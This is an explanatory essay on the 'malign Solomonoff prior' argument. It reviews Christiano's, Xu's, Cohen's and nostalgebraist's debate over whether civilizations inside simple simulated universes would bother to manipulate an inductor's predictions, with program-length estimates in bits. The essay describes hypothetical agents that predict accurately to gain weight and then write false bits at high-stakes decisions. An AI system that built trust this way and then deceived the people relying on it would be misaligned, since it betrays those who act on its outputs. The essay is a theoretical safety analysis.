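# Would Distant Civilizations Bother to Influence Solomonoff Inductors? The Objections and the Replies

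## What is the argument, and where does motive enter it?

The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to strings of data by treating every computer program as a possible source of the data and giving short programs more weight than long ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s, and computer scientists and philosophers have since studied it as an idealized answer to the question of how much credence a hypothesis deserves before any evidence. A Solomonoff inductor is a reasoner that predicts its next data using this prior or an approximation of it.

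In 2016 the AI safety theorist Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that a Solomonoff inductor would be open to manipulation. Some very short programs simulate entire universes, and civilizations may arise in some of those universes. A civilization that understood its position could simulate other universes in turn and try to change what the inductor predicts. Such civilizations are called simulators, and people who accept the argument call the inductor's prior "malign".

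The argument requires simulators that can influence Solomonoff inductors, and enough of them must choose to do so. The second requirement, the motive premise, is a claim about what minds quite unlike ours would want, while the rest of the argument is about program lengths.

### How the prior turns data into predictions

The starting point is a universal machine, which is a computer or programming language that can run anything any other computer can run. Give it a program p, written as a string of ℓ(p) bits, and it prints some output. Now take a string of data x, for instance the readings of a camera encoded as 0s and 1s. The Solomonoff prior gives x the weight

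M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), with one term for every program p whose output begins with x.

Strictly, the sum includes only minimal programs, so adding unused bits to the end of a program doesn't make it count again. M(x) is roughly the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when fed coin flips. The flips produce any particular 20-bit program with probability 1 in 2^20.

To predict, the inductor conditions on what it has seen. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 stands for the data followed by a 1. In practice this means throwing out every program that got the past data wrong and letting the survivors vote with their weights. (Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the two possible continuations can add up to less than M(x); one then rescales them to sum to 1.)

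Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints 0101 followed by only 1s. Their weights are 2^(−20) and 2^(−30), so the shorter program outweighs the longer by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the inductor assigns a probability of about 99.9 percent to the next bit being 0. In general, a hypothesis 10 bits shorter than an equally accurate rival starts about 1,000 times likelier and keeps that lead as long as their predictions agree. Conversely, if only one candidate in 1,000 meets some condition, requiring that condition adds a penalty of about 10 bits to a hypothesis. Alien psychology enters the arithmetic this way, with the rarity of a motive counted as another penalty in bits.

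The formula does not depend on running time. A program that runs for longer than the age of our universe before printing its first bit gets the same weight as a program of the same length that prints immediately. Simulating a whole universe can therefore be "simpler" than simulating one room of it, because the initial state of a universe may have a much shorter description than the present state of a room.

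The weights depend on the choice of universal machine, so there are many Solomonoff priors. Any universal machine can imitate any other once it has read a suitable prefix, so program lengths on two machines differ by at most the length of that prefix. But the prefix can be long, and a universe with a short description under one prior may need a long one under another. No computer can calculate any of these priors exactly, and one of the objections to the motive premise relies on this.

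### The argument in six steps

In Christiano's example, someone in the year 2020 records a camera's output, conditions the prior on the recording, and uses the resulting predictions for decisions with a lot of money at stake. We would like the inductor to settle on the intended model, the program that describes the real world and reads off the sensor. Its physics may be short, but locating the camera adds more length, since the program has to pick out Earth among the planets and this sensor among everything on Earth, and then encode how the sensor turns light into bits. Christiano thought the result would still be far shorter than any existing compression algorithm, yet long enough that another program could be shorter. He proposed the following candidate.

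1. A short program lays down a universe with simple laws and runs it for a very long time. Life evolves somewhere in it. Some of that life has preferences and spreads, until beings with goals control much of what happens. The program itself contains no mention of them.

2. One of these civilizations works out its own physics completely, initial conditions included. It compares formal languages, finds those in which its universe has a very short description, and concludes that its own behaviour contributes to the Solomonoff priors built on those languages.

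3. The civilization looks for an output channel, meaning a place or pattern in its universe from which a program might read the bits it outputs. Short reading rules carry more weight than long ones, so it asks where short rules would look. In a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule) the answer might be the single cell that was switched on at the start. It then takes control of that place, or of many such places at once. Whether beings inside a program could know that they had picked a live channel is a dispute of its own.

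4. It simulates other universes in search of inductors. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, quotes the passage in which Christiano describes this search. The civilization looks for spots where someone is using the prior for important decisions, and above all for spots where the version in use puts a lot of weight on the civilization's own universe. It picks a spot at random, favouring those where it has more to gain.

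5. It writes into its channel the same bits that the inductor's sensor will record. The program that contains the civilization therefore predicts the data correctly, and it survives the conditioning while less accurate programs drop out.

6. When an important decision comes up, the civilization writes something false, chosen so that whoever relies on the inductor will act as the civilization prefers.

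A program that contains a whole civilization could be a shorter explanation of a camera feed than a program about the camera. The intended model has to specify which sensor to read, while the simulators' program leaves that choice to the beings inside it. They concentrate on data streams that belong to inductors facing important decisions. If one stream in 1,000 were of that kind, a civilization that spread its effort over those alone would give each of them 1,000 times the weight it would get from a program that treated all streams alike, a gain of about 10 bits. This advantage is the anthropic update, and Christiano believed it was much larger than in this example.

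He also made the point more formally, using the distribution q of all the data streams that feed important decisions made with the prior. If the score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, no fixed distribution can score better than q on average over those decisions. Simulators who reproduce q will therefore tend to gain weight as data accumulate. This guarantee is an average over many inductors, so the intended model may well do better for one particular camera, provided the bits needed to name that camera don't outweigh the model's advantage in prediction.

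The steps of the argument differ in how much they depend on a civilization's ability and how much on its willingness. The first depends on neither, because it is a conjecture about what simple universes contain. The second requires ability, and willingness can mostly be assumed, since a civilization has plenty of other reasons to study physics. The third requires both the skill to identify the likely channels and a decision to devote resources to occupying them, even though doing so has no local use. The fourth also requires both ability and willingness, but with far more computation. The fifth requires accurate simulation and the patience to tell the truth for a long time. The sixth depends almost entirely on willingness, because writing the wrong bit is no harder than writing the right one.

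A civilization that loses interest early does the inductor no harm. If it never takes up the project, its universe's output is whatever physics produces there, and the program that contains it will most likely stop matching the camera within a few bits. If it completes the fifth step and goes no further, the inductor gets good predictions from an unexpected source. Christiano suspected that some fraction of simulators would keep predicting accurately forever, though he expected most to have an agenda.

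### Xu's restatement

Four years later, Mark Xu (2020) restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* for readers who had struggled with the original. He takes little credit for the ideas, but his examples make the argument's structure easier to see.

One of them is a deliberately clumsy programming language that works like Python, except that every character outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write any real program is nearly always to spell out one command, exec, in this tenfold style. That command runs quoted text as ordinary Python, so the rest of the program can go inside the quotation marks. If the clumsy language had some security property that Python lacks, these programs would not have it, because they run their code as Python.

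Xu then asks which program best predicts what a certain human will type next. The program might simulate the person and the surrounding room, the whole Earth, or our universe from its beginning. It might also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and print what the human types in their simulation. If that universe is simpler than ours, this last program can be the shortest. Like the exec command, it produces its output indirectly, but it does so through beings with values of their own.

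He illustrates an output channel with a program that simulates our universe and, starting in the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Humans could control the program's output by moving iron to and from the Moon. But the condition is far too complex for the program to carry much weight, so nobody has reason to do this. A civilization in a simpler universe with a simpler output channel might have reason to control its output.

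The most important passage for the motive premise in Xu's essay is his answer to the objection that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then deceives must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program describes only a universe and a rule for reading it. The simulators in that universe think of the deception and carry it out for their own reasons, so it doesn't have to be written into the program and adds nothing to its length.

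That answer explains why the argument depends so heavily on what the simulators want. If civilizations left to evolve on their own never cared about inductors, one could still write a program whose inhabitants care, by building the motive into them. But those instructions would lengthen the program, and the saving that made the hypothesis competitive would shrink or disappear. So the argument works only if the motive arises by itself, at least often enough that its rarity adds fewer bits than the simulators save elsewhere.

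Xu thinks this is not much to ask. He describes the argument as "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim", since one suitable universe is enough even if most civilizations are too complicated or don't care. That is true, but the universe must also be simple compared with every other program that predicts the data equally well, and it matters whether one civilization in ten has the motive or one in a trillion.

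### Why would a civilization want to?

Xu takes the motive from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as gaining resources. He applies it first within a single universe, where beings with preferences expand their influence until they control most of it. He then applies it to other universes, where these beings would also want to control inductors' decisions. His example, which he admits is contrived, is an inductor whose owners ask it what program they should write and run next. Simulators would like the answer to be a program that serves their values. They would prefer a program that recreates the simulators themselves, since this would give them entry to a universe they could not otherwise reach.

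A civilization can have this motive without any unusual beliefs about itself, but it must care about events it will never observe, in places it cannot visit. Many possible goals don't require caring about such events, but many do, such as wanting there to be as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs.

Christiano's original post argued for the motive differently. He conceded that the behaviour of alien civilizations is very hard to predict, but we can study our own from the inside. He proposed that if our civilization has a plausible motive for doing something, there is a non-negligible chance that it will do it. This argument doesn't require simulators to typically pursue the strategy. A small chance is enough, because it adds few bits to the description length. The claim is modest, but it generalizes from a sample of one, inferring from what humans might plausibly do that civilizations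 in general would do it often enough for the argument to work.

About five years after the post, Michael Cohen published a critique of it. Christiano replied that the original had been unclear and offered a story in its place, narrated in the first person plural by members of a civilization in the simulators' position. He warned that the story was meant to be vivid and was not especially realistic.

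The people in the story have spread through their universe and lasted a very long time. They find that their physics is extremely simple in one particular model of computation; perhaps a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) with 22 internal states describes all of it. They have also simulated a vast number of other civilizations, so they know which models of computation civilizations tend to invent. Perhaps one in a million invents something like Turing machines. The people in the story see simple Turing machines as a by-product of how computer science happens to develop in certain societies, not as something deep or beautiful.

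They take the discovery as a clue, because a universe that arose naturally would have no special reason to be short in that language, while one that existed because somebody was working through short programs in that language would look just like theirs. They begin to suspect that they exist mainly inside the reasoning of someone who is thinking about Solomonoff induction and who lives in a world with more intrinsic importance than their own. They had wondered about such things before, but now the possibility seems pressing, and they set aside a tiny fraction of their resources for influencing the world outside. For a civilization of that size, this means something like a billion billion years of study. They learn what inductors are like and what decisions inductors face, then write their messages into whatever channels they can control with little effort. They continue even though no reply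 ever comes.

The motive in the story is more elaborate than the one Xu borrows from instrumental convergence, and it requires more of the simulators. They must draw a conclusion about their own status from the form of their physics, then judge that the outer world matters enough to act on. In Christiano's own account, the evidence for the conclusion is indecisive, because many different structures could produce the same physics and the people inside cannot tell which one they are in. The judgment that the outer world matters depends on their values, and nothing in the physics compels it. The story does show that a civilization could want to influence the outer world without being stupid or deranged, but it does not indicate how common such civilizations are.

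Elsewhere in the exchange, Christiano described a simpler motive, closer to Xu's. A civilization that cares about something like human flourishing can bring about more of it in another universe if someone there relies on the prior. It doesn't need to suspect anything about its own reality. Later retellings tend to assume the motive as part of the scenario. For example, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, which takes the argument seriously but with many reservations, describes a world called Predictoria, where an agent predicts with the prior, and a simple universe called Adversaria, which evolves a civilization that wishes to influence Predictoria.

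Christiano wrote that his main uncertainty about the broader question was whether any sophisticated civilizations would be motivated to try to influence inductors. He added that the answer may depend on the kind of inductor involved and on how much reasoning there is time for, because these determine whether the inductor's prediction is linked to the civilization's decision in the right way. A civilization that saw no such link would have no reason to spend resources on the attempt, whatever its values. Cohen had granted the reasons for wanting influence, supposing a civilization knew how to get it, and had mostly attacked that supposition. Christiano was confident on this point. He thought the comparison of program lengths overwhelmingly favoured the simulators, and said he could not see where he and Cohen disagreed.

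Critics have raised four objections to the motive premise. Simulators may have no way to know that there are inductors to influence, or that anyone would act on the predictions. Finding and imitating those inductors may take more resources than the simulators think the influence is worth. Civilizations with different goals may have no common reason to adopt this strategy. And the idea of patient beings extending their influence into other universes may come from projecting human expansionism onto minds that nobody knows anything about.

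## How many civilizations would have to bother?

Each of these objections, if correct, would make the motive rarer. The damage to the argument depends on how rare the motive can become before the simulators' programs lose to their rivals. That threshold is easy to calculate from an estimate of how the programs compare in length, but the estimates are little better than guesses.

Suppose civilizations arise in many simple universes, and a fraction f of them, weighted by the prior, influence inductors. The programs that contain the others soon drop out, so the participating civilizations as a group keep a fraction f of the weight the group would have had if every civilization had taken part. This is a penalty of log2(1/f) bits, which is about 20 bits if one civilization in a million takes part and 40 bits if one in a trillion does.

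In his original post, Christiano considered a case where one in 1,000 civilizations tries to influence the inductor. He thought the resulting 10-bit penalty was significant but no great obstacle, and that the true rate was quite a bit higher. Cohen agreed that 10 bits is small compared with the full description of a world like ours, but warned against treating it as negligible. The inductor's prediction depends on the difference in length between competing programs, and two very long programs can differ by less than 10 bits.

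An obstacle that stops 90 percent of civilizations adds only 3.3 bits to the simulators' penalty. Christiano made this point about the difficulty of finding a simple model of one's own physics, writing that it hardly matters if 90 percent of civilizations fail at that unless there are a lot of different obstacles of the same size. Ten independent obstacles of that size would add 33 bits and leave one civilization in ten billion.

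### The participation threshold

Let X be the number of bits by which the simulators would lead the intended model if every civilization took part. The odds in their favour are then 2^X to 1. If only a fraction f takes part, the odds fall to f × 2^X to 1, and the simulators' share of the combined weight is

f × 2^X / (1 + f × 2^X).

If the simulators have a lead of X bits over the intended model and act in a fraction f of worlds, they hold more than half of the combined weight when f exceeds 2^(−X). Christiano put this to Cohen as a challenge. Anyone who grants the simulators that lead and still expects the intended model to win has to argue that they would not act in even 2^(−X) of worlds.

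In his example the simulators start with odds of 1,000 to 1, which gives them 99.9 percent of the weight. If half of them lose interest, the odds are 500 to 1 and they still have 99.8 percent. Extending his example, if only one in 100 participates, they have 91 percent, and if one in 1,000 does, they and the intended model have 50 percent each. At one in 100,000 they have about 1 percent. A loss of interest therefore makes almost no difference until participation gets close to one in 1,000, and below that the simulators' share shrinks roughly in proportion.

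Christiano believed that X was enormous. To illustrate, he supposed, arbitrarily, that one in 2^1000 of the rules for reading bits out of a universe would pick out a particular camera. Perhaps one in 2^600 would pick out the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. Participation would have to fall below about one in 10^120 to cancel this 400-bit gap. Differences in taste among civilizations could hardly make the motive that rare, so there would have to be a reason that stopped practically all of them.

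Cohen thought this was the wrong comparison because simulators spread their weight over all the data streams they would like to influence. Our camera gets only a share of that weight, so they too need bits to pick it out. Christiano answered that the number of bits needed is just the logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence, and he considered this rather small.

A civilization could save effort by choosing very few targets, but then it would probably miss us. If 1 percent of such civilizations happened to choose our camera, the other 99 percent would do us no harm, and the resulting penalty of about 7 bits would offset the saving. The relevant fraction is therefore the share of civilizations that act on the particular data stream in question.

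*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) restates the standard result that, when the prior is used to predict a deterministic, computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. This limits the number of errors that civilizations can cause, however many take part. But one error is enough for Christiano's argument if it comes at an important enough decision.

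### Cohen's estimates

Cohen also proposed a stronger rival than the intended model: a program that runs through possible worlds, finds the data streams that matter to decision-makers there, and outputs those streams in proportion to their weight in the prior. This direct program gets the anthropic update without relying on a civilization to provide it, and it has no goal that would lead it to falsify a later bit.

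The gain could be large. A camera that guides a robot is no easier to locate than any other spot on Earth. If there are a quadrillion such spots, a program limited to the important ones could save up to 50 bits over one that has to pick out the camera from all of them. Christiano acknowledged that the intended model would realistically be something like this, but he doubted that it could be short enough.

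His reason was that the direct program has to describe the decision-makers' prior. He argued that describing a programming language within that same language usually takes much more code than describing a simple universe in which life evolves. Cohen replied that the simulators face a similar overhead. Advanced civilizations live only in universes that can support general computation, so universes that organize themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as those that organize themselves into simple life.

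He eventually gave numerical ranges for the comparison. Each is a 50 percent interval for the estimate he would reach if he thought about it alone for an hour and wrote up his reasoning.

| Requirement | Cohen's estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program's output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The civilization guesses well which output it controls | 40, revised to 25 | 18–150, revised to 15–60 |
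| It decides to influence inductors by imitating important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| It decides to deceive them | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the simulators** | **96, revised to 81** | |
| **Direct program for finding important data streams** | **30** | **18–100** |

Both sides also include an unknown term for getting beyond the most trivial programs, which Cohen left out because it cancels. Guessing the output is the largest term because, in his view, a universe's inhabitants can't learn from anything inside it how a program reads that universe.

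Cohen assigned a total of 20 bits to the two decisions, in effect estimating that one civilization in a million would try to deceive an inductor. Christiano called this "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible" and said it depended on how many resources the influence required. He also saw no reason to count two decisions, since a civilization that makes the effort to imitate important data presumably intends to exploit it. Cohen had separated them to allow for civilizations that output correct bits only to keep their own simulation running.

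On these figures, the simulators would lose even if every civilization had the motive. They trail the direct program by 66 bits, or by 51 after the revision. With every civilization motivated, they would still trail by 46 or 31 bits, and a 31-bit deficit means odds of about two billion to one against them. They would lose even if they all took part and guessed the output perfectly, because the first two items in the table already come to 36 bits, which is more than the direct program needs.

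The ranges leave more room for a different result, but Cohen said they were fairly correlated, so low values should be compared with low values. At the low ends, using the revised range for the output, the simulators need 44 bits and the direct program needs 18. The motive accounts for 9 bits of that 26-bit deficit. At the high ends, the simulators need 187 bits and the direct program needs 100, and the motive accounts for 47 of the 87 bits between them. In both cases, the simulators would still lose if every civilization bothered. If the revised estimates for the simulators are kept and only the direct program's estimate changes, the motive decides the outcome when the direct program needs between 61 and 81 bits. This is within Cohen's range, though at least twice his best guess.

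Christiano's figure was far more favourable to the simulators. In the original post, he thought it plausible that they accounted for more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight on programs that do anything interesting. The total penalty, including that for the decision to take part, would then be less than 20 or 30 bits. Against a 30-bit rival, the simulators would be at least level, and perhaps 10 bits or more ahead.

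The theory of the prior can't settle the two men's disagreement of several dozen bits, because a different universal machine could easily add that many to either side. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that which machine to choose is still an open question.

### Searching for signals instead of important data

Christiano objected that Cohen's table treats the two programs unequally. The direct program can search many worlds for something worth predicting, while the simulators' program gets a single world and works only if its inhabitants find the output channel. He proposed letting the simulators' program search too. It could scan many possible worlds for a pattern that a civilization could make if it wanted to influence the prior, then output the bits it found there. This search would replace the first three items in the table.

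The question is then whether any pattern that a civilization can produce on purpose is easier to specify than an important prediction. Christiano thought it extremely likely that one would be. A program might look for the highest-energy experiments, for instance, or for the sequence that appears most often. He found it hard to imagine any rule for finding important predictions that didn't have an obviously simpler counterpart for finding something a civilization could control.

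A search also makes it matter less that few civilizations would want to take part. If the program looks for a beacon, a signal that almost never arises except by design, it passes over every civilization that stays silent. Running time adds nothing to a program's length, so it can pass over a million silent civilizations, or a trillion, without losing weight in the prior. Christiano therefore expected the 15-bit penalty for deciding to take part to largely disappear.

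Cohen agreed that the search would save the simulators a significant amount. But he thought the program would have to look for patterns that a civilization seems to have made, which is harder than looking for patterns that it could make. The program would also need a rule for combining several beacons or choosing between them, and one for translating a physical structure into bits. His very preliminary view was that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

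On this version, the outcome can depend on the motive. If the search for signals is shorter by 15 bits, the simulators win when more than about one civilization in 33,000 takes part. If it is shorter by 8 bits, they need more than one in 256. Cohen's estimate of one in a million leaves them 5 bits behind in the first case and 12 bits behind in the second. Participation of one in 1,000, which Christiano considered too pessimistic, puts them 5 bits ahead in the first case and 2 bits behind in the second.

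If silent civilizations drop out of the search without adding any bits, only Cohen's 5 bits for the decision to deceive remain. The simulators would then be 3 to 10 bits ahead, even though hardly any civilizations take part. But Cohen's estimate is also compatible with the search for important data being the shorter one, in which case the simulators lose however willing they are to take part.

Objections to the motive premise matter most when the rest of the comparison is close. If every margin from 100 bits behind to 100 bits ahead were equally likely, a motive penalty of 20 bits would change the winner in only 10 percent of cases.

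### Acting one time in a hundred

A civilization that thinks the project would take too many resources could leave to chance whether it takes part. In his story about a civilization in the simulators' position, Christiano suggested that it could act with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise concentrate on its other interests. The resources it would expect to use would fall to a hundredth, while the simulators would lose only about 7 bits. He doubted that they would want to give up even those 7 bits, but he thought the example showed how few resources an attempt could take.

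Cohen replied with the example of a pair of shoes that costs $100, which is more than he is willing to pay. If he bought them with a probability of 1 percent, his expected cost would be $1, but he would get the shoes only one time in a hundred. Randomizing reduces the expected benefit as much as the expected cost, so it can't turn a bad purchase into a good one.

Cohen also thought the idea misdescribed how agents behave. He argued that a civilization that places 1 percent of its value on other universes does not act, 1 percent of the time, as if it valued nothing else. He compared acting that way to taking instructions from tea leaves. He thought Christiano's story overrides reasonable behaviour a few bits at a time, step after step, until the civilization's goals explain little or nothing of what it does.

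Christiano accepted that acting less often reduces the simulators' weight in proportion. But their influence over the prediction depends on their share of the total weight, which may fall much less. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in their favor, simulators who act 1 percent of the time still have odds of 10 to 1, or 91 percent of the total weight. They get more than nine tenths of the influence with a hundredth of the resources. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against them, acting 1 percent of the time cuts their share from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent, and Cohen's comparison to shoes is fair.

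This also answers the complaint about tea leaves, at least for simulators who are well ahead, because acting at random can be the policy that serves their goals best. Let R be the odds in their favour if they all act, and let c be the cost of acting for certain, as a multiple of what complete control would be worth to them. If influence is proportional to their share of the weight, acting with probability f brings them fR/(1 + fR) and costs fc. The net gain is largest at

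f = (√(R/c) − 1)/R,

which is positive whenever c is smaller than R. (If the formula gives more than 1, they should simply act.) Take R = 1,000 and a project that costs ten times what complete control is worth, so that c = 10. Acting for certain would be foolish. Acting with a probability of 0.9 percent gives them 90 percent of the influence at an expected cost of 9 percent of its value.

The calculation assumes that all the simulators adopt the same policy and that no one else is competing for the prediction. Christiano said his reply could fail if many other civilizations were trying to control the same sequence, or if some model other than the intended one had much more weight. Cohen's direct program would be such a model if it is as short as he thinks.

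The inductor's beliefs must also depend on the civilization's probability of acting. Christiano thought they would if the civilization committed early enough or its policy was predictable enough. In a deterministic universe, a coin lands the same way every time the program runs, so the 1 percent must come from averaging over many universes whose inhabitants reason alike.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* applies the same idea to rivalry between universes. If 100 universes have equal influence over a decision and want different things, each could act with a 1 percent chance and receive a hundredth of the resources in expectation. Xu thinks this might be worthwhile if the resources are vast enough. If the universes choose independently, there is a 37 percent chance that none acts, a 37 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 26 percent chance that several do and interfere with each other.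 Together, the 100 universes give up the same 7 bits as a single civilization that acts 1 percent of the time.

### Is one interested universe enough?

If a single suitable universe is enough, as Xu claims, these fractions seem irrelevant. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, he supports the claim by estimating how little code such a universe needs. He starts from Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with simple rules and rich behaviour. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu uses the smallest, reasoning that simulators can concentrate on inductors whose universal machine suits them.

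He then allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Its eight bytes are enough to specify a grid of 8 by 8 cells. As evidence that this is sufficient, Xu notes that a pattern of 10 live cells can grow without limit, and that a pattern of 12 can copy itself in a related automaton called HighLife. Unlimited growth and self-copying fall far short of intelligence, and he says he is no expert. His total is also about seven times the 18 bits Cohen allowed for a civilization to emerge, although Xu's figure includes the reading rule and Cohen's omits the bits needed to get beyond trivial programs.

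Even if the estimate is right, the existence claim doesn't remove the participation penalty. Suppose a fraction f of the universes with civilizations contain an interested one, regardless of program length. Adding n bits to a program allows 2^n variants, so an interested civilization should appear once n reaches about log2(1/f). If f is one in a trillion, that takes about 40 extra bits.

Forty bits is only 5 bytes, so Xu is right that we shouldn't expect a motive to be absent from every simple universe just because it is rare. But the shortest program that produces an interested civilization is then 40 bits longer than the shortest program that produces any civilization, so it has about a trillionth of the weight, which is the same penalty as before.

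Xu also argues that the programs have plenty of length to spare. By the time anyone uses the prior for an important decision, the data will show that someone is using the prior, that the decision is important and which universal machine is in use. He guesses that this amounts to at least a megabyte of raw information, and concludes that the programs that survive the conditioning will be at least a million bytes long. Specifying a universe with a civilization takes only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves nearly all of them for specifying further properties that make its inhabitants more likely to want to influence this particular decision. He concedes that the argument has some problems with the order of its steps.

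However, a megabyte of data doesn't need a megabyte of program. A very short program can print a million zeros, and the intended model may produce a long camera recording from simple physics and a description of where the camera is. Some of the data, such as random noise in the sensor, may be impossible to compress. But then every program that reproduces the data, including the simulators', needs extra length to encode that part.

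Each bit of the spare length that a program uses halves the program's weight. A program that uses 100 bits to make its civilization more interested can match its rivals' weight only if they are at least 100 bits longer for some other reason. A megabyte that all the programs need does not make any of them simpler than the others.

The anthropic update can help the simulators more than their rivals, but Xu's estimates of it are much smaller than a megabyte. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a universal machine that suits a given civilization, which gives simulators who ignore the other universes an advantage of 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important, they gain another 10. All else being equal, a lead of 30 to 40 bits over the intended model would let the simulators win with participation as low as one in a billion or one in a trillion.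 The same lead could disappear against Cohen's direct program, because that program also selects for important decisions and Cohen saw no great difficulty in building it on whichever version of the prior the simulators would use.

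## Could a civilization know that there are inductors to influence?

Simulators who want to influence an inductor need some reason to think that one exists. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so a universe that a program can simulate never contains a true Solomonoff inductor. The simulators live inside a program themselves, so the most they can find or build is an approximation. In 2024 nostalgebraist argued that this was a gap in the case for a malign prior, because supporters of that case wrote about simulators searching for universes where someone uses the prior but never explained what such a search could find.

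### Why no simulator can run a true inductor

No computer can calculate a Solomonoff inductor's predictions exactly. If one could, we could write a short program that uses the computer to predict the program's own next bit, then prints whichever bit was given the lower probability. However much of the program's output the computer had received, it would never give the correct next bit a probability above one half. But given enough output from any program that keeps printing bits, a Solomonoff inductor predicts the next bit with near certainty.

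A computer can approximate the prior from below by running the first n programs for n steps each and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with x. As n grows, the total rises towards M(x). But nobody can tell how far it still has to rise, because a program that has printed nothing in a trillion steps may print x in the next few. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as the calculation continues, and there is no general way to know when it is close to the correct value.

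Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the objection that it is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. They answer the objection that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by noting that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two answers conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge. If he is right, simulators who learn that somebody approximates the prior would also need to know which approximation it is before they could tell what that person's inductor will predict.

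A true inductor could exist in a universe whose physics no program can reproduce. If the inductor were the only uncomputable thing there, simulators could run that universe until someone first consulted the inductor. They would then know what data it had received and what its owners wanted to learn. After that, they would have to follow a separate history for each possible answer, so each bit of the answer would add a bit to the description of the history they wanted. Other programs would face the same difficulty, since they could predict the answers no better than noise. But the simulators would have to believe in uncomputable universes, and their own would not be an example of one.

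### The gap between using the prior and understanding its users

Most of the dispute is about computable universes whose inhabitants use an approximation of the prior. An approximation can't wait forever for programs that may never print anything, so it has to cut slow programs off or give them less weight. nostalgebraist expected that people with practical decisions to make would go further and favour fast programs outright. The simulators' program is extraordinarily slow, because a civilization has to arise and do its research before the program prints a useful bit. On this view, simulators can influence the exact prior but can't calculate it, and the procedures they can calculate would give their program almost no weight.

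The problem can also be put in terms of computing power. To run the simulators' program as far as their message, an inductor's owners need at least as much computation as the simulators' whole universe has used by then. To simulate those owners, the simulators need at least as much computation as the owners use. Both requirements can't be met if each simulation takes up only part of the universe that contains it, so the simulators can't simulate an inductor powerful enough to run their program as far as their message.

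nostalgebraist showed what goes wrong if they try. The simulators simulate a universe whose inhabitants run an approximation of the prior, and that approximation runs the simulators' own program. Their simulation now contains a copy of themselves, which contains a copy of their simulation, and so on. Each copy runs more slowly than the original because it shares the computer with irrelevant galaxies and with all the other programs in the approximation. Suppose, for illustration, that the copy ages one year for every 1,000 years that pass outside. The bit that the copy writes in its millionth year turns up when the simulators are in their billionth. They wrote the same bit 999 million years ago and can't change it.

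The simulators could try to reason ahead of the simulation. nostalgebraist granted that this might work for finding an output channel, since people who have read a channel once will probably read it again. Deciding what to write there is harder, because the simulators would have to forecast events in another world over an extremely long period.

nostalgebraist concluded from these cases that someone who is one of many items in any search can steer it only by understanding how the whole search will go. But if one item understands that much, the searcher could throw away the others and consult that one. So the argument for a malign prior works only if using the prior takes much more computing power than understanding its users well enough to control them. nostalgebraist thought this might be true, but objected that nobody had shown it.

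### Is approximate knowledge enough?

One commenter answered that such gaps are everywhere. Algorithms that solve the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency, and an inductor that works through programs by brute force leaves a lot of room for a cleverer algorithm. The commenter compared the simulators to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess what officials look for in an expert they trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a second government staffed with copies of the experts.

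Somebody else pointed out that the other nine can do the same, so no expert can count on steering the outcome. That is a good reason to doubt that any particular expert will succeed, but it doesn't refute the commenter's point, since all ten are reasoning about a process none of them can simulate.

nostalgebraist was more worried that small errors might not stay small. The comparison was with the flow of air over a wing. Air has so little friction that it is tempting to leave friction out, but friction creates a thin layer of slow air along the wing's surface, and a calculation without that layer gets the forces badly wrong. If simulators could calculate the exact prior, the prior they studied would be the same one that contained them. With approximations, the inductor they study contains a cruder version of them, which studies a still cruder inductor. nostalgebraist did not claim to know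 whether this series settles down, only that the idealized argument never raises the question.

The same commenter replied with the example of chess programs. A program choosing a move has to model an opponent who is modeling it in turn, and it can't follow this regress to the end. One common method is to assume that both players move at random beyond a certain depth, which is absurd as a description of chess but works quite well. The commenter offered this as a reason to begin with the idealized argument, not as proof that the errors stay small.

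In some formal models, programs can query a predictor that is also predicting them. These models avoid contradictions by letting the predictor, called a reflective oracle, answer at random in some cases. A critic thought that messages sent through such a predictor would be noise, because if people always do the opposite of what they hear predicted, the only consistent prediction is a coin toss. The other side replied that most cases are less perverse. If only two of 2^100 possible messages are consistent, narrowing the message to those two supplies 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify it. Both sides wanted a mathematical model of the simulators' actual situation, but neither had one.

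A computable target is easier to specify. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* described an inductor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and stops each one after a fixed number of steps. Such an inductor still makes few mistakes compared with any short, fast program that predicts well. But another commenter noted that a limit on running time will usually exclude even our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. The limit would exclude the simulators' universe for the same reason, unless the people who set it had an enormous amount of computing power.

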